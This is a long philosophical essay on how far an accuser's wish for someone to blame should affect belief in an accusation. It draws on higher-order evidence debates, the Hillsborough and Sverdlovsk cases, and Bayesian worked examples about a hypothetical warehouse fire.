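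Most accusations fall somewhere between the benzene and Deep Blue cases, because an outsider can check only some of the evidence. An outsider can read the inspectors' notice, for example, but may have to take the neighbours' word that the lights had flickered for weeks. The neighbours also chose which facts to collect, whereas the accounts in Lewis's example contain all the figures. An outsider could confirm every fact the neighbours offer and still not know what they left out. Lewis is right that the motive cannot replace an examination of the evidence, but it can be a reason to ask whether the evidence is complete.

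### Whether doubts about one's reasoning are evidence about the event

Lewis was mostly concerned with how people treat their opponents. Philosophers also disagree about what people should do when they have reasons to doubt their own reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022), many epistemologists hold that such reasons can rationally affect beliefs about the world.

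In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye describes a detective who rationally concludes from fingerprints and witness testimony that John is the murderer. Somebody then reminds the detective that he has not slept for days, which makes people worse at assessing evidence. Should he become less confident that John did it?

Worsnip thinks that people should lose confidence in such cases. Under the opposite view, which he calls Anti-Significance, only the evidence about the event should count. On that view, the detective should stay confident if the fingerprints and the testimony support John's guilt, because the detective's tiredness has no connection with the murder.

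Tal defends this view in *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?*. He argues that a warning about one's own irrationality must be either misleading or superfluous. This seems to leave out people who cannot tell which it is, and he responds with an analogy. A traveller has a duty to reach Rome and has directions that she knows are accurate and can easily follow. Someone offers her a second set, which is either accurate and quicker or leads to a random destination. She should keep to the first. Tal thinks the original evidence is like the first set, because it is always a perfect guide to what that evidence supports.

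The traveller can easily follow her directions, but people often cannot tell what their evidence supports. Tal accepts this, and also accepts that a warning is frequently a better guide to what the evidence supports than a person's own judgement. But he thinks that following the warning is merely prudent, like getting a good night's sleep, and that rationality doesn't require people to do whatever would improve their chances of believing rationally.

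Tal illustrates this with a man called Watson, who learns from psychologists that he is terrible at assessing evidence but has decent instincts. Watson is slightly more likely to reach the belief his evidence supports by following a hunch than by thinking carefully. Tal denies that this makes the hunch a rational basis for belief. If Watson were a detective and charged a suspect on a hunch, despite clear evidence of innocence, we would want him to retire.

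Titelbaum reaches a similar conclusion in *Rationality's Fixed Point* with a different argument. He starts from a principle most philosophers accept, that it is irrational to hold a belief while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose there were a rule that people should believe whatever an authority tells them, and an authority told someone that rationality forbids believing what authorities say. Under the rule, that person should believe the statement. But anyone who believes it must also think that rationality forbids believing it, which the principle rules out.

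Adding an exception for statements that contradict this one rule would not be enough, because several rules can combine to produce the same problem. Titelbaum therefore thinks every rule of rationality needs an exception for false claims about what rationality requires. It follows that nobody can rationally hold a false belief about what rationality requires, however good the testimony for it. He calls this the Fixed Point Thesis and limits it to truths people can know by reasoning alone.

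Titelbaum applies his view to Greg and Ben, who reason equally well and have the same evidence. Greg draws the right conclusion and Ben makes a mistake. When they discover that they disagree, most philosophers would tell both to become less confident, but Titelbaum thinks Greg should keep his belief.

Titelbaum considers what he thinks is the best objection. If a thousand people who were better than Greg at such problems all disagreed with him, he would surely have to give way at some point. And if a thousand experts should change his mind, one equal should presumably make him a little less sure. Titelbaum answers that anyone who accepts this must also let the experts persuade Greg that he had misjudged the original evidence. That belief would be false, and it would concern what rationality required of him, so by the Fixed Point Thesis it could not be rational.

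Many people would rather give up the thesis than side with Greg against a thousand experts. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) rejects the thesis, starting from the natural thought that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken.

The best reply to Tal and Titelbaum is that their advice suits people who can already see what their evidence supports. As Worsnip points out, people can follow Anti-Significance only by judging for themselves whether their evidence is good enough, and a neighbour who is angry with the owner will judge that it is. Tal could answer that this is a fault in the neighbour rather than in the rule.

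Tal and Worsnip agree, though, that people who want beliefs that fit their evidence would usually do well to heed a warning. This concession by Tal matters more than his conclusion when deciding how much to believe an accusation. The two disagree about whether someone who ignores a warning is irrational or only imprudent.

Anti-Significance also concerns people's own beliefs, so it doesn't help an outsider who has to rely on somebody else's judgement. Tal himself says that we should not be influenced by the opinion of somebody we know is guessing. So a stranger who has only a neighbour's word should take the neighbour's motives into account, even if the neighbour has good evidence and may ignore them himself.

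### Cheap charges of bias

Motives might matter in principle and still be of little use, because people are bad at judging one another's. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues along these lines in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). A liberal could dismiss his opinions because he is a well-off straight white man, and a conservative could dismiss them because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anybody can find or invent a bias that favours either side of almost any question. A defender of the warehouse owner can say that the neighbours want a culprit, and the neighbours can answer that the defender resents safety regulations.

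People also notice bias selectively. Alexander describes an experiment in which supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video about the conflict. Its makers had tried to keep it neutral, but each group thought it favoured the other side.

It can be hard to know which way to adjust for a motive. If a plumber and a teacher disagree about cutting teachers' pay, the teacher has more at stake but probably also knows more about teaching. If King Edward and a Jew disagree about whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be monstrous to discount the Jew's opinion because of his interest in the matter. Alexander admits that he has no principle for deciding when to trust the more affected party less and when to trust them more. Likewise, after the warehouse fire, the sister of one of the dead may want a culprit more than anyone else does, but she may also be the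 only person her brother told about sparks from a socket.

Alexander accepts some charges of bias. He thinks people should look for bias in themselves and listen when a trusted friend raises the possibility in private. Between strangers, he thinks a charge is fair if it gives someone surprising information, if the person making it can measure the bias, or if a less biased source is available. The charge that "people always want someone to blame" surprises nobody. Researchers have measured this bias, but it is usually weak enough to justify only a small reduction in credence. The charge is most useful when a fire investigator with no stake in the case has also examined the wiring, because outsiders can then rely on the investigator instead.

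Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, sets out more exact conditions for discounting someone who disagrees with us. We need reason to think that some factor tends to bias judgements about the question and that it is present in the person's case. We must also know of nothing that would counteract it.

Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably give his opinion less weight, and your reason doesn't depend on assuming that you were right about Kirsten. But if he is also a professional contest judge, specially trained to avoid favouritism, it is no longer clear that he is biased. We might be unaware of such a corrective only because we haven't looked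 for one, so Ballantyne suggests the further condition that we have searched adequately.

He thinks people often lack good reason to believe that these conditions hold. We have only a rough idea of what biases people, and experiments have found that we sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are. We judge whether someone is biased by watching how they behave, and the fundamental attribution error can mislead us about what their behaviour means. We rarely look for things that might counteract bias in people who disagree with us, because we assume that objective people would agree with us. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw more self-interest in the US president's actions than students who supported it did.

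People are more generous when they look for bias in themselves than in others. They judge others by what they do, but themselves by introspection, which cannot detect most biases. Someone who has tried hard to be fair may mistake the effort for success. Even arguing against their first opinion, a recommended remedy, can leave people more convinced of it.

Ballantyne thinks that if we can seldom dismiss those who disagree with us as biased, their disagreement should make us less confident in our own opinions. So an outsider who thinks the fire was an accident can't ignore the neighbours merely because they want a culprit, and the neighbours can't ignore the landlords who defend the owner.

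These are good reasons to be careful with charges of bias, but not reasons to give them up. Ballantyne accepts that we can discount Aksel's father, and scientists who deny human-caused climate change while taking money from the oil industry. A relative suing the warehouse owner is in much the same position as Aksel's father, and so is the owner. It is harder to decide whether to discount neighbours who have only a general wish for a culprit.

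Setting the rule in advance would also make charges of bias less selective. Ballantyne mentions that deans and journal editors step aside from decisions in which they have an interest, without anyone having to prove they would be unfair. An outsider could likewise decide to give less weight to every witness with money or reputation at stake, before learning what any of them will say.

### Hillsborough

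A rule that discounted only accusers' claims would be one-sided. People who may be blamed for a harm want it to look like an accident or somebody else's fault, and they sometimes control the evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* lists the motives of the accused, the accusers and the institutions involved as things to consider.

On 15 April 1989, Liverpool supporters arrived for a football match at the Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield, and a dangerous crush built up outside the turnstiles. The police commander, David Duckenfield, agreed to open an exit gate, and about 2,000 people came in. The police had not closed off a tunnel leading to two fenced pens that were already full, and many supporters walked down it. The crush there led to 97 deaths, the last in 2021. That afternoon Duckenfield told a football official that supporters had forced the gate. At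 an inquest in 2015 he admitted that this was a lie.

Police officers also told journalists that the supporters were drunk and violent. Four days after the disaster, *The Sun* published allegations that some had robbed the dead, under the headline "The Truth". The coroner had taken blood-alcohol readings from the dead, including the children.

Lord Justice Taylor, who led the public inquiry, rejected the police's account within four months and named the failure of police control as the main reason for the disaster. Yet in 1991 an inquest jury returned verdicts of accidental death. In 2012 the Hillsborough Independent Panel examined the documents and found that the police had substantially amended 164 officers' statements, and removed or changed unfavourable comments about the force in 116 of them. The High Court then quashed the verdicts. In 2016 a second inquest jury found that the victims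 had been unlawfully killed and that supporters' behaviour had not contributed. Duckenfield's personal guilt is less certain, since a criminal jury acquitted him of gross negligence manslaughter in 2019.

The bereaved families wanted somebody to answer for the deaths, and in 1991 anyone who knew the research on blame could have told them that they could not accept an accident. But they were right about the police. The police's account also assigned blame, and the officers who spread it had a strong motive of their own. Someone who distrusted all explanations that assign blame would have doubted both accounts and wrongly favoured the verdict of accidental death.

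Hillsborough shows that knowing people want a culprit helps little until we also ask who wants which culprit and how far they have been able to act on that wish. It is only one case, so it can't show that accusers are usually right, and Lucia de Berk's colleagues were wrong about her.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, some of it sold illegally. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

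Both governments had motives. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting to an accident at a weapons laboratory would have meant admitting it had broken the treaty. The United States, during the Cold War, had reason to want the Soviets to be guilty. The Soviet account could also have been true, because anthrax does occur in livestock and people do catch it from meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found it plausible after Soviet doctors presented it in detail.

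Meselson later led a team to the city to investigate. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which indicated that victims had inhaled the spores. The team also worked out where the victims had been in the daytime, and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. The line matched the wind direction on a day shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that tainted meat would not have produced. President Boris Yeltsin had already acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

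The American accusation was true, but the same motive also lay behind a much weaker one. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in South-East Asia with a poison that fell as "yellow rain". Meselson and others found that the yellow spots were largely bee droppings, though the United States never withdrew the charge. We can tell the two accusations apart by the map of victims and the analysis of the droppings, but not by the accusers' wish to find the Soviet Union guilty.

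Somebody who favours extra scepticism can reply that we should count both sides' motives. That seems right, but it weakens the argument considerably. If we discount the denials of the accused as well as the claims of their accusers, we no longer have a general reason to trust denials more. The two motives don't simply cancel out either, because we should usually look hardest at the motive of whoever controls the evidence. The Soviet authorities could seize medical records, and the police at Hillsborough could rewrite statements, while the bereaved families could do neither. In other cases, the accused is a single nurse and the hospital decides which deaths are suspicious.

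### Whether to presume against conspiracy theories

Philosophers have had a similar argument about conspiracy theories. Generalists think that being a conspiracy theory is itself a reason to give a theory less credence, while particularists think we should judge each one on its own evidence.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute goes back to Karl Popper, who accepted that conspiracies happen but thought few succeed, because few things turn out as anyone intended. He therefore considered it a mistake to explain social events by looking for the people who planned them. Charles Pigden, who became a leading particularist, answered him in 1995. Pigden points out that historians accept many conspiracy theories they would have doubted if they had started with a general presumption against such theories. Dentith, another particularist, argues that people usually start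 with too low a prior probability for conspiracies because they underestimate how often conspiracies have happened.

David Coady defines a conspiracy theory differently, as an explanation that contradicts the official one at the time. On that definition, the claim that the Soviet military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak was a conspiracy theory in Moscow and the official view in Washington. Moscow officially accepted the claim in 1992, but the evidence about the wind had not changed. A presumption against conspiracy theories in this sense would be a presumption in favour of official accounts, no more reliable than the government giving them.

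Generalists can answer that many conspiracy theories share a fault. Steve Clarke argues that they tend to survive by adding new assumptions whenever evidence goes against them. He says the theory that Elvis Presley's funeral was faked led to no successful predictions, whereas suspecting a conspiracy helped the journalists investigating Watergate predict what the people involved would do. Pigden objects that Clarke has not shown that conspiracy theories in general are like the one about Elvis.

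In *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, Noordhof (2025) argues that there is no general presumption against conspiracy theories, but that some kinds have features that create one, so it is wrong to believe them without enough evidence to overcome it. He argues that we must still examine theories case by case. His view conflicts with particularism only if particularists insist that nothing but evidence for or against the theory itself should count. Dentith's idea of weak suspicion brings the two positions closer, though Dentith does not think such suspicion can justify rejecting a theory.

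The first of Noordhof's four features is that a theory contradicts an official account that the relevant experts support well. The expert support is needed because governments sometimes mislead people. His example is the British government's "dodgy dossier" on Iraq. According to press reports at the time, parts of it came from a twelve-year-old PhD thesis. The believer must also be at least dimly aware that the theory has this feature. A patient who hears from a trusted doctor that the authorities are hiding a vaccine's dangers has arguably done nothing wrong in believing it.

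Noordhof compares some of these features to evidence about one's own reasoning, such as knowing that one is tired and that tiredness makes people overconfident. He therefore asks whether particularists reject all such evidence or only when it counts against conspiracy theories, and if the latter, why. A particularist who agreed with Tal could reject all of it, but one who thought the sleepless detective should lose confidence would find the question harder to answer.

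The difficulty for Noordhof is deciding which experts to count. He means those whom a society accepts as authorities, and he allows that they may be unreliable. Soviet doctors publicly supported the story about tainted meat, so a resident of Sverdlovsk who blamed the army would have faced a presumption against the truth. Expert support is much weaker evidence when the accused party employs the experts or decides what they may say. With that qualification, Noordhof's position seems better than either extreme. Independent experts who have examined a case are usually right more often than people who have not, so disagreeing with them is a reason for doubt even before one studies the details.

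But that doubt comes from what the experts have found, and would be the same whether or not anyone wanted a culprit. And most accusations are not conspiracy theories. Neighbours who say that the warehouse owner neglected his wiring are not alleging a secret plan, and the official inspectors have already found fault with the wiring. Noordhof's presumption would apply to the neighbours if several independent investigators had blamed lightning and the neighbours claimed that the owner had bribed them all.

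## What a known motive does to the probability

Arithmetic can settle part of the dispute between people who discount accusations because the accusers want a culprit and people who think that motive is irrelevant. On the morning after the warehouse fire, nobody has yet heard of the owner's fine. If an owner's wrongdoing causes one in ten such fires, the prior probability that it caused this one is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. All the figures about the warehouse are invented.

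### The value of an accusation

The neighbours accuse the owner. How far this should raise an outsider's credence depends on how often they would have accused an innocent man.

In 1,000 fires like this one, the owner would be at fault in 100, and the neighbours would accuse him in 90 of those. Careful neighbours would also accuse 18% of innocent owners, which adds 162 false accusations from the other 900 fires. An accusation would be five times as likely when the owner is at fault as when he is innocent (90% against 18%), and 90 of the 252 accusations would be true.

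1/9 × 5 = 5/9, which is a credence of about 36%.

Now suppose the neighbours want a culprit so much that they accuse 75% of innocent owners. They make 675 false accusations, and the likelihood ratio falls to 90/75, or 1.2.

1/9 × 1.2 = 2/15, which is a credence of about 12%.

An outsider who had trusted the neighbours and then learned of their wish should therefore lower the credence given to the accusation from 36% to 12%. Sceptics about blame are right that the wish can make an accusation nearly worthless as evidence, though 12% is still slightly above the initial 10%. If the neighbours would have accused the owner whatever had happened, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 10%.

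*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* makes this point with two respected archaeologists, both Mormons. One announces evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, which Mormons are already inclined to believe. The other announces evidence that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines, which nobody has any reason to want to be true. The claims sound equally unlikely, but the one about the Zulus deserves more attention, because the archaeologist probably has some new reason for making it. If a large community turned out to believe the Zulu claim on religious grounds, the claim would lose this advantage, but it would be no less likely than it was before the announcement.

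Yudkowsky makes much the same point about flying saucers in a passage that Econlib (2011) quotes. Many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, but this is evidence against aliens only if there would be fewer such people in a world with aliens, perhaps because the aliens would suppress them.

That condition sometimes holds for blame. Suppose one neighbour's heater may have started the fire. If it did, he has a strong reason to accuse the owner, so he could be more likely to accuse the owner when the owner is innocent. If he would accuse a guilty owner 60% of the time and an innocent one 75% of the time, the ratio is 0.8, and his accusation should lower an outsider's credence from 10% to about 8%. A general wish for a culprit does not have this effect, because people have it whether or not the owner is guilty.

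A strong motive to find evidence for a claim can also make a failure to find it count more against the claim. A reader of *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* pointed out that if many people badly want evidence for a claim and have found very little, there probably isn't much. Suppose the neighbours spend a year looking for proof against the owner, with an 80% chance of finding it if he is guilty and a 10% chance of finding something that looks like proof if he is innocent. If they find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 20/90, and credence in his guilt falls from 10% to about 2%. It would fall far less if nobody had looked very hard.

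The number of accusers matters only to the extent that they reached their views independently. If ten neighbours did, and each accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is about 6.2, enough to raise credence from 10% to 41%. If nine of them were repeating what the first had said, and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, credence should rise only to 12%, the same as with one accuser. People who want a culprit are likely to pass on a story that names one, so the popularity of such a story is often weak evidence that it is true.

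### Evidence that makes the accusation unnecessary

A fire investigator then finds that someone replaced a blown fuse with a nail. Suppose this finding is 20 times as likely if the owner's wrongdoing caused the fire as if it did not.

2/15 × 20 = 8/3, which is a credence of about 73%.

The finding multiplies the odds by 20 whatever the neighbours wanted, because their wish could not have put a nail in the fuse box before the fire. Credence would be 69% without any accusation and 92% with one from the careful neighbours. Their motive affects the total only by changing how strongly their accusation counts as evidence.

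Even that influence disappears if an outsider can see everything the neighbours were relying on. One fact screens off another if the second no longer changes the probability once the first is known. Suppose the neighbours accused the owner only because the warehouse lights had flickered for weeks, and the electricity company has a complete log of the flickering. An outsider who has read the log learns nothing more from the accusation. If the log has a ratio of 6, credence should be 40%. Also multiplying by the accusation's ratio of 5 would give 77%, but would count the flickering twice.

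The neighbours' motive affects only how well their accusation reflects the flickering, so once we have the log, we can ignore the motive too. Lewis was right about this kind of case, in which an outsider can check the figures. But the condition is hard to meet in full. The neighbours may have noticed things no log records, and an outsider who doesn't understand electrical faults still has to trust someone else's reading of it. If the only person who can read the log is suing the owner, that person's motive affects how much we should trust the reading.

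### Evidence that somebody selected

Motive can also affect which facts an outsider sees. People who want a culprit may look only for evidence against the owner, report only what supports blaming the owner, or discard what doesn't.

Suppose a warehouse has ten things to check, such as the alarm, the exits and the sprinklers. Each is faulty 60% of the time when the owner's wrongdoing caused a fire, and 40% of the time otherwise. A fault therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and an item in good order has one of 2/3. A neighbour truthfully tells an outsider about three faults. Taken at face value, they raise the outsider's credence that the owner's wrongdoing caused the fire from 10% to 27%.

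1/9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3/8

But suppose the neighbour checked all ten things and would have reported every fault. Then the seven he left out must have been in good order. Counting them as well brings credence down to about 2%, so a report of only three faults, even if all three are real, is good evidence in the owner's favour. An outsider should think worse of the owner than at the start only if the neighbour reports at least six faults.

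Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a clever arguer who wants to sell a box that may contain a diamond and mentions only signs that it does. Yudkowsky says in the comments that a listener's credence should rise with each sign and then drop sharply when the arguer finishes, because the listener then knows the arguer has no more to offer. The same pattern holds in the warehouse example. If a phone call interrupts the neighbour just after he has described the third fault, the outsider knows only that there are at least three, and the outsider's credence should be about 12%. If the neighbour returns from the call and says that was all, it should fall to 2%.

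An outsider who doesn't know how many things the neighbour checked can't do this sum, but can ask him or get the full inspection report. Asking whether he is biased would be less useful. A neighbour with no wish to blame anyone might also mention only faults because they are more interesting, and his account would need the same correction.

Destroyed evidence is harder to allow for, because nobody can go back and count it. It also tends to favour whoever did not control it. After the Hillsborough disaster, the police removed criticism of the force from their officers' statements, which made what was left of those statements weaker evidence for the police.

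Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress that choosing what evidence to gather and judging the evidence one has need separate standards. People can look first for signs of the owner's guilt without making an error, as long as they don't treat the results as a fair sample.

### Allowing for one's own wish

The outsider has been judging other people's motives, but the neighbours' own wish may already have affected their credence.

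The economist Michael Thaler offers a model of what may have happened. In Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, people weigh their prior and the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but act as if they had received one extra piece of evidence in favour of what they want to believe. The model uses the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition:

log(new odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (m₁ − m₀)

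Here m₁ is how attractive it is to believe the claim, m₀ is how attractive it is to believe its opposite, and φ is how susceptible the person is to such motives. If φ is zero, or the two beliefs are equally attractive, the last term is zero and the equation reduces to Bayes' theorem.

Adding a term to the log odds multiplies the odds by some number. If a neighbour knew that his wish had doubled his odds, he could undo the effect by halving them. A felt credence of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, would become odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. The same correction would lower a felt 90% to 82% and a felt 10% to 5%. It is largest in percentage points for people who are unsure, and someone with very strong evidence would not change sides because of it.

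### How Thaler detected motivated reasoning

People with different beliefs usually have different information, so disagreement alone is poor evidence of bias. Thaler avoided this problem by giving people news from which an unbiased person would learn nothing.

He asked Americans questions with numerical answers, such as the murder rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They gave a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than that number. The message came at random from either a source called True News, which was always right, or one called Fake News, which was always wrong. They estimated the probability that it came from True News, and better estimates gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

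Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower than their guess has no reason to trust a message that says "higher" more than one that says "lower". Yet the 897 participants who preferred one political party thought a message was about 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party than when it didn't. The gap was larger among strong partisans and appeared on eight of the nine political topics. Participants rated messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, between the two.

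Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political questions. A false message always pushed people further in the direction they were already wrong, and past motivated reasoning may have caused that error. They might have been cheering for their party rather than saying what they believed, but they could already have done that in their first guesses, and they still moved those guesses further in their party's favour after reading the messages.

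A year later Thaler repeated the experiment with 1,050 new participants. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on the other political questions, so the effect is real but its size varies with the question.

In the original experiment, the gap in log odds was 0.453, so people gave welcome news odds about 1.6 times those they gave unwelcome news. If the wish raised the odds of welcome news as much as it lowered the odds of unwelcome news, it changed each by a factor of about 1.25. Correcting for that would lower a felt 50% only to 44%. The doubling in the warehouse example is therefore much larger than the average effect of party loyalty on a single message. But a neighbour who has spent weeks collecting evidence may have made the same mistake many times. Four separate distortions of 1.25 would multiply his odds by about 2.4, so his felt 50% should be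 29%.

### Why the size of the correction is hard to know

Researchers on blame have mostly studied onlookers, so anyone correcting for a relative's or neighbour's wish for someone to blame has to borrow figures for other motives, which are an uncertain guide. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2022), more than 1,500 people judged how far to trust messages, many of them about matters such as infant mortality and children's survival of leukaemia. They trusted good news 0.2 points less than bad news, which is no real difference. In the same research, people trusted news that suited their party 5.3 points more, and news that they had done well 8.5 points more.

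So a belief can be comforting without distorting anyone's judgement. We may not need to correct for the motive of a neighbour who would merely find the world less bleak if somebody were at fault, but we probably do if his own reputation depends on the answer. The case of someone who is afraid for his own building is less clear, because the good news in the experiment was mostly about other people.

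The correction also varies from person to person. In an experiment in Qiao's *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants saw a ball from one of two urns and estimated the probability that it came from Urn X. The urns were in one of two carts, and participants didn't know which cart the computer had chosen. The same colour could be evidence for Urn X in one cart and against it in the other. When participants stood to earn more if the answer was Urn X, their estimates were 1.7 points higher on average.

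Participants varied widely around that average. Estimates rose by only 0.5 points among the majority, who had weighed both carts, but by 8.4 points among the roughly 17% who had relied on whichever cart fitted the ball better. A neighbour who has settled on one story about the owner may therefore need a larger correction than one who still has several in mind, although judging coloured balls is very different from explaining a fatal fire.

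Whether people are arguing may affect their reasoning as much as their partisanship does. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) point out that someone whose confidence comes from a wish responds to new evidence much like someone whose confidence comes from good earlier evidence. They praise Thaler's design as sharp, but note that real information seldom comes from a source that is always right or always wrong.

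They looked instead at the order in which people learned things, which should not affect an unbiased person's final opinion. In one experiment, people learned which party's members supported a ballot proposal either before or after reading reasons for and against it, and the order made no difference. In another, people had to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. A neighbour who has promised to speak against the owner at a public meeting should therefore be more suspicious of his own opinion than one who has only read about the fire.

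A wish might influence which belief people adopt without acting as extra evidence. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) proposes a model in which people first estimate the probabilities correctly but unconsciously, then adopt the belief with the higher expected value, counting the benefits and harms of accepting it if it is true and if it is false. Suppose blaming the owner is worth 10 to a neighbour if he is right and 4 if he is wrong, while calling the fire an accident is worth 6 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. If the evidence puts the owner's guilt at 30%, blaming him has an expected value of 5.8 and calling it an accident 4.2, so the neighbour blames the owner.

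0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.2

The neighbour consciously believes the owner is guilty, as he would with these values at any probability above about 17%. How sure he feels reflects the difference between the two values and isn't a probability, so there is no reason to think halving his odds would recover the 30%. Rigoli offers the model as a theory, not a result, and Thaler's experiments did not test between the two accounts. If Rigoli's model is right, the neighbour would do better to set his feeling aside and work through the evidence again, or ask someone with nothing at stake to do it.

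Other errors may push in the opposite direction. Hahn and Harris describe experiments from the 1960s in which people watched someone draw coloured chips from a bag and had to judge which bag it was. The participants changed their minds in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' theorem requires. If the neighbours also underreact to evidence, that error may lower their credence while their wish raises it. Correcting only for the wish could then leave them further from the right answer.

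### Correcting twice

Worsnip gives no figure for how much signs of motivated reasoning should lower a person's confidence, and without one, people can easily make the same correction more than once.

A neighbour may distrust his wish and give the evidence against the owner less weight than it seems to deserve, lowering his probability from 50% to 33%. He then reads about motivated reasoning and halves his odds again, to 20%. If the wish had doubled his odds, 33% was the right answer. He may also tell an outsider "about one in three" after making the first correction, and the outsider may then halve the odds again.

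Outsiders can make this mistake by themselves. The neighbours' accusation has a ratio of 1.2 rather than 5 because they want a culprit. An outsider who starts at 10% and uses the lower ratio arrives at 12%. If the outsider then halves the odds because "people always want somebody to blame", the probability falls to about 6%, which is below the starting point even though nobody has offered any evidence that the owner is innocent.

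It is safer to work out what the wish distorted and correct that. The outsider should lower the accusation's likelihood ratio if the wish made the neighbours accuse too readily, and allow for what they left out if it made them report selectively. Thaler mentions a version of the model by Guy Mayraz in which the wish distorts the prior instead. A neighbour who suspects that his own prior is distorted should start again from a better one and weigh the evidence as usual.

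### Which fires to compare it with

One way to get the 10% prior is to count how often the owner was at fault in similar fires, but every fire is similar to many different groups of fires. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Suppose the city's records contain three such groups, and the warehouse fire belongs to all of them.

| Comparison class | Owner at fault | Prior | After an accusation with a ratio of 1.2 | After the investigator's finding as well |
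|---|---|---|---|---|
| All warehouse fires | 20 of 200 | 10% | 12% | 73% |
| Warehouse fires that began at night | 10 of 50 | 20% | 23% | 86% |
| Warehouse fires that killed someone | 4 of 12 | 33% | 38% | 92% |

Changing the reference class raises credence after the accusation from 12% to 38%, about as much as going from hardly trusting the neighbours to trusting them. Two people could agree completely about the neighbours' motives and still disagree about the owner, because one was thinking of warehouse fires and the other of fatal ones.

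A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer fires. Two more guilty owners among the 12 fatal fires would have made the prior 50%, and two fewer would have made it 17%. There may have been only one or two fatal fires that began at night in a rented building, and a rate based on so few means little. No formula determines how narrow the class should be, but it is reasonable to prefer features that probably affect the cause, such as the age of the wiring, to those that don't, such as the colour of the door.

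The records may also be wrong. Every rate in the table is too high if investigators blame owners too readily, and too low if careful owners are good at hiding what they did.

A feature used to choose the reference class can't count again as evidence. Someone who takes the prior from fatal fires has already allowed for the deaths, and should not raise the probability further because two people died. Likewise, a sceptic might take the prior from past accusations, on the grounds that most people whom a crowd blames after a disaster turn out to be innocent. The sceptic should not then lower it further because the crowd wanted someone to blame. In the imaginary 1,000 fires with eager neighbours, about 12% of the accusations were true, and that figure already reflects both the accusation and the wish behind it.

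People can choose a reference class that favors the answer they want, such as fatal fires if they want the owner to be guilty or the mistakes of crowds if they want him to be innocent. Choosing a class before working out the answer, or trying several, reduces the influence of that preference. On all three priors in the table, the owner is probably not at fault if the only evidence is an accusation from people who want a culprit, but he probably is at fault once the investigator has found the nail.

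## How much the blamed party's earlier involvement should count

The calculation so far leaves out the owner's fine for faulty wiring. Inspectors issued it before the fire, so, like the nail in the fuse box, it was not a result of anyone's wish to blame someone for the deaths.

Earlier involvement is a blamed party's real connection to a harm before it happened, such as a past violation, a similar act, presence at the scene or the ability to cause the harm. Such a connection limits how far the argument for extra scepticism can lower our credence in the accusation. An outsider who gives the neighbours' accusation no weight still has to take account of the fine, though the fine may be weak evidence too.

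### What the fine is worth

The outsider again starts at 10%, and the investigator has not yet found the nail in the fuse box. Suppose every owner whose wrongdoing caused a fire has a fine like this one. The likelihood ratio then depends only on what share of innocent owners of comparable warehouses have one too. If half do, the ratio is 2.

1/9 × 2 = 2/9, which is a credence of about 18%.

If only one in fifty has a similar fine, the ratio is 50.

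1/9 × 50 = 50/9, which is a credence of about 85%.

Whether the fined owner is probably at fault or probably innocent depends on how common such fines are. Neighbours who have just heard about the fine seldom know this, but the inspectors could tell them.

Both figures are upper limits because they assume that inspectors had fined every guilty owner. Inspectors are not that thorough, so an owner without a fine could still be guilty. If they had fined only 60% of guilty owners, the ratios would be 1.2 and 30, and credence would be 12% or 77%.

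We also need the rate of fines among warehouses that burned through no fault of the owner, which may be higher than the rate among warehouses in general. Old buildings tend to have fines, and they also catch fire more often for reasons that aren't the owner's fault. If one warehouse in fifty has a fine, but one in ten of those that burned through no fault of the owner does, the ratio is at most 10 and credence at most 53%.

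### Ability, presence, similar acts and carelessness

A suspect who could not have started a fire is cleared, but being able to start it is strong evidence against a suspect only if few other people could have. If starting the fire required a key to the fuse room, having a key is strong evidence when it is the only one, but very weak evidence when there are forty copies.

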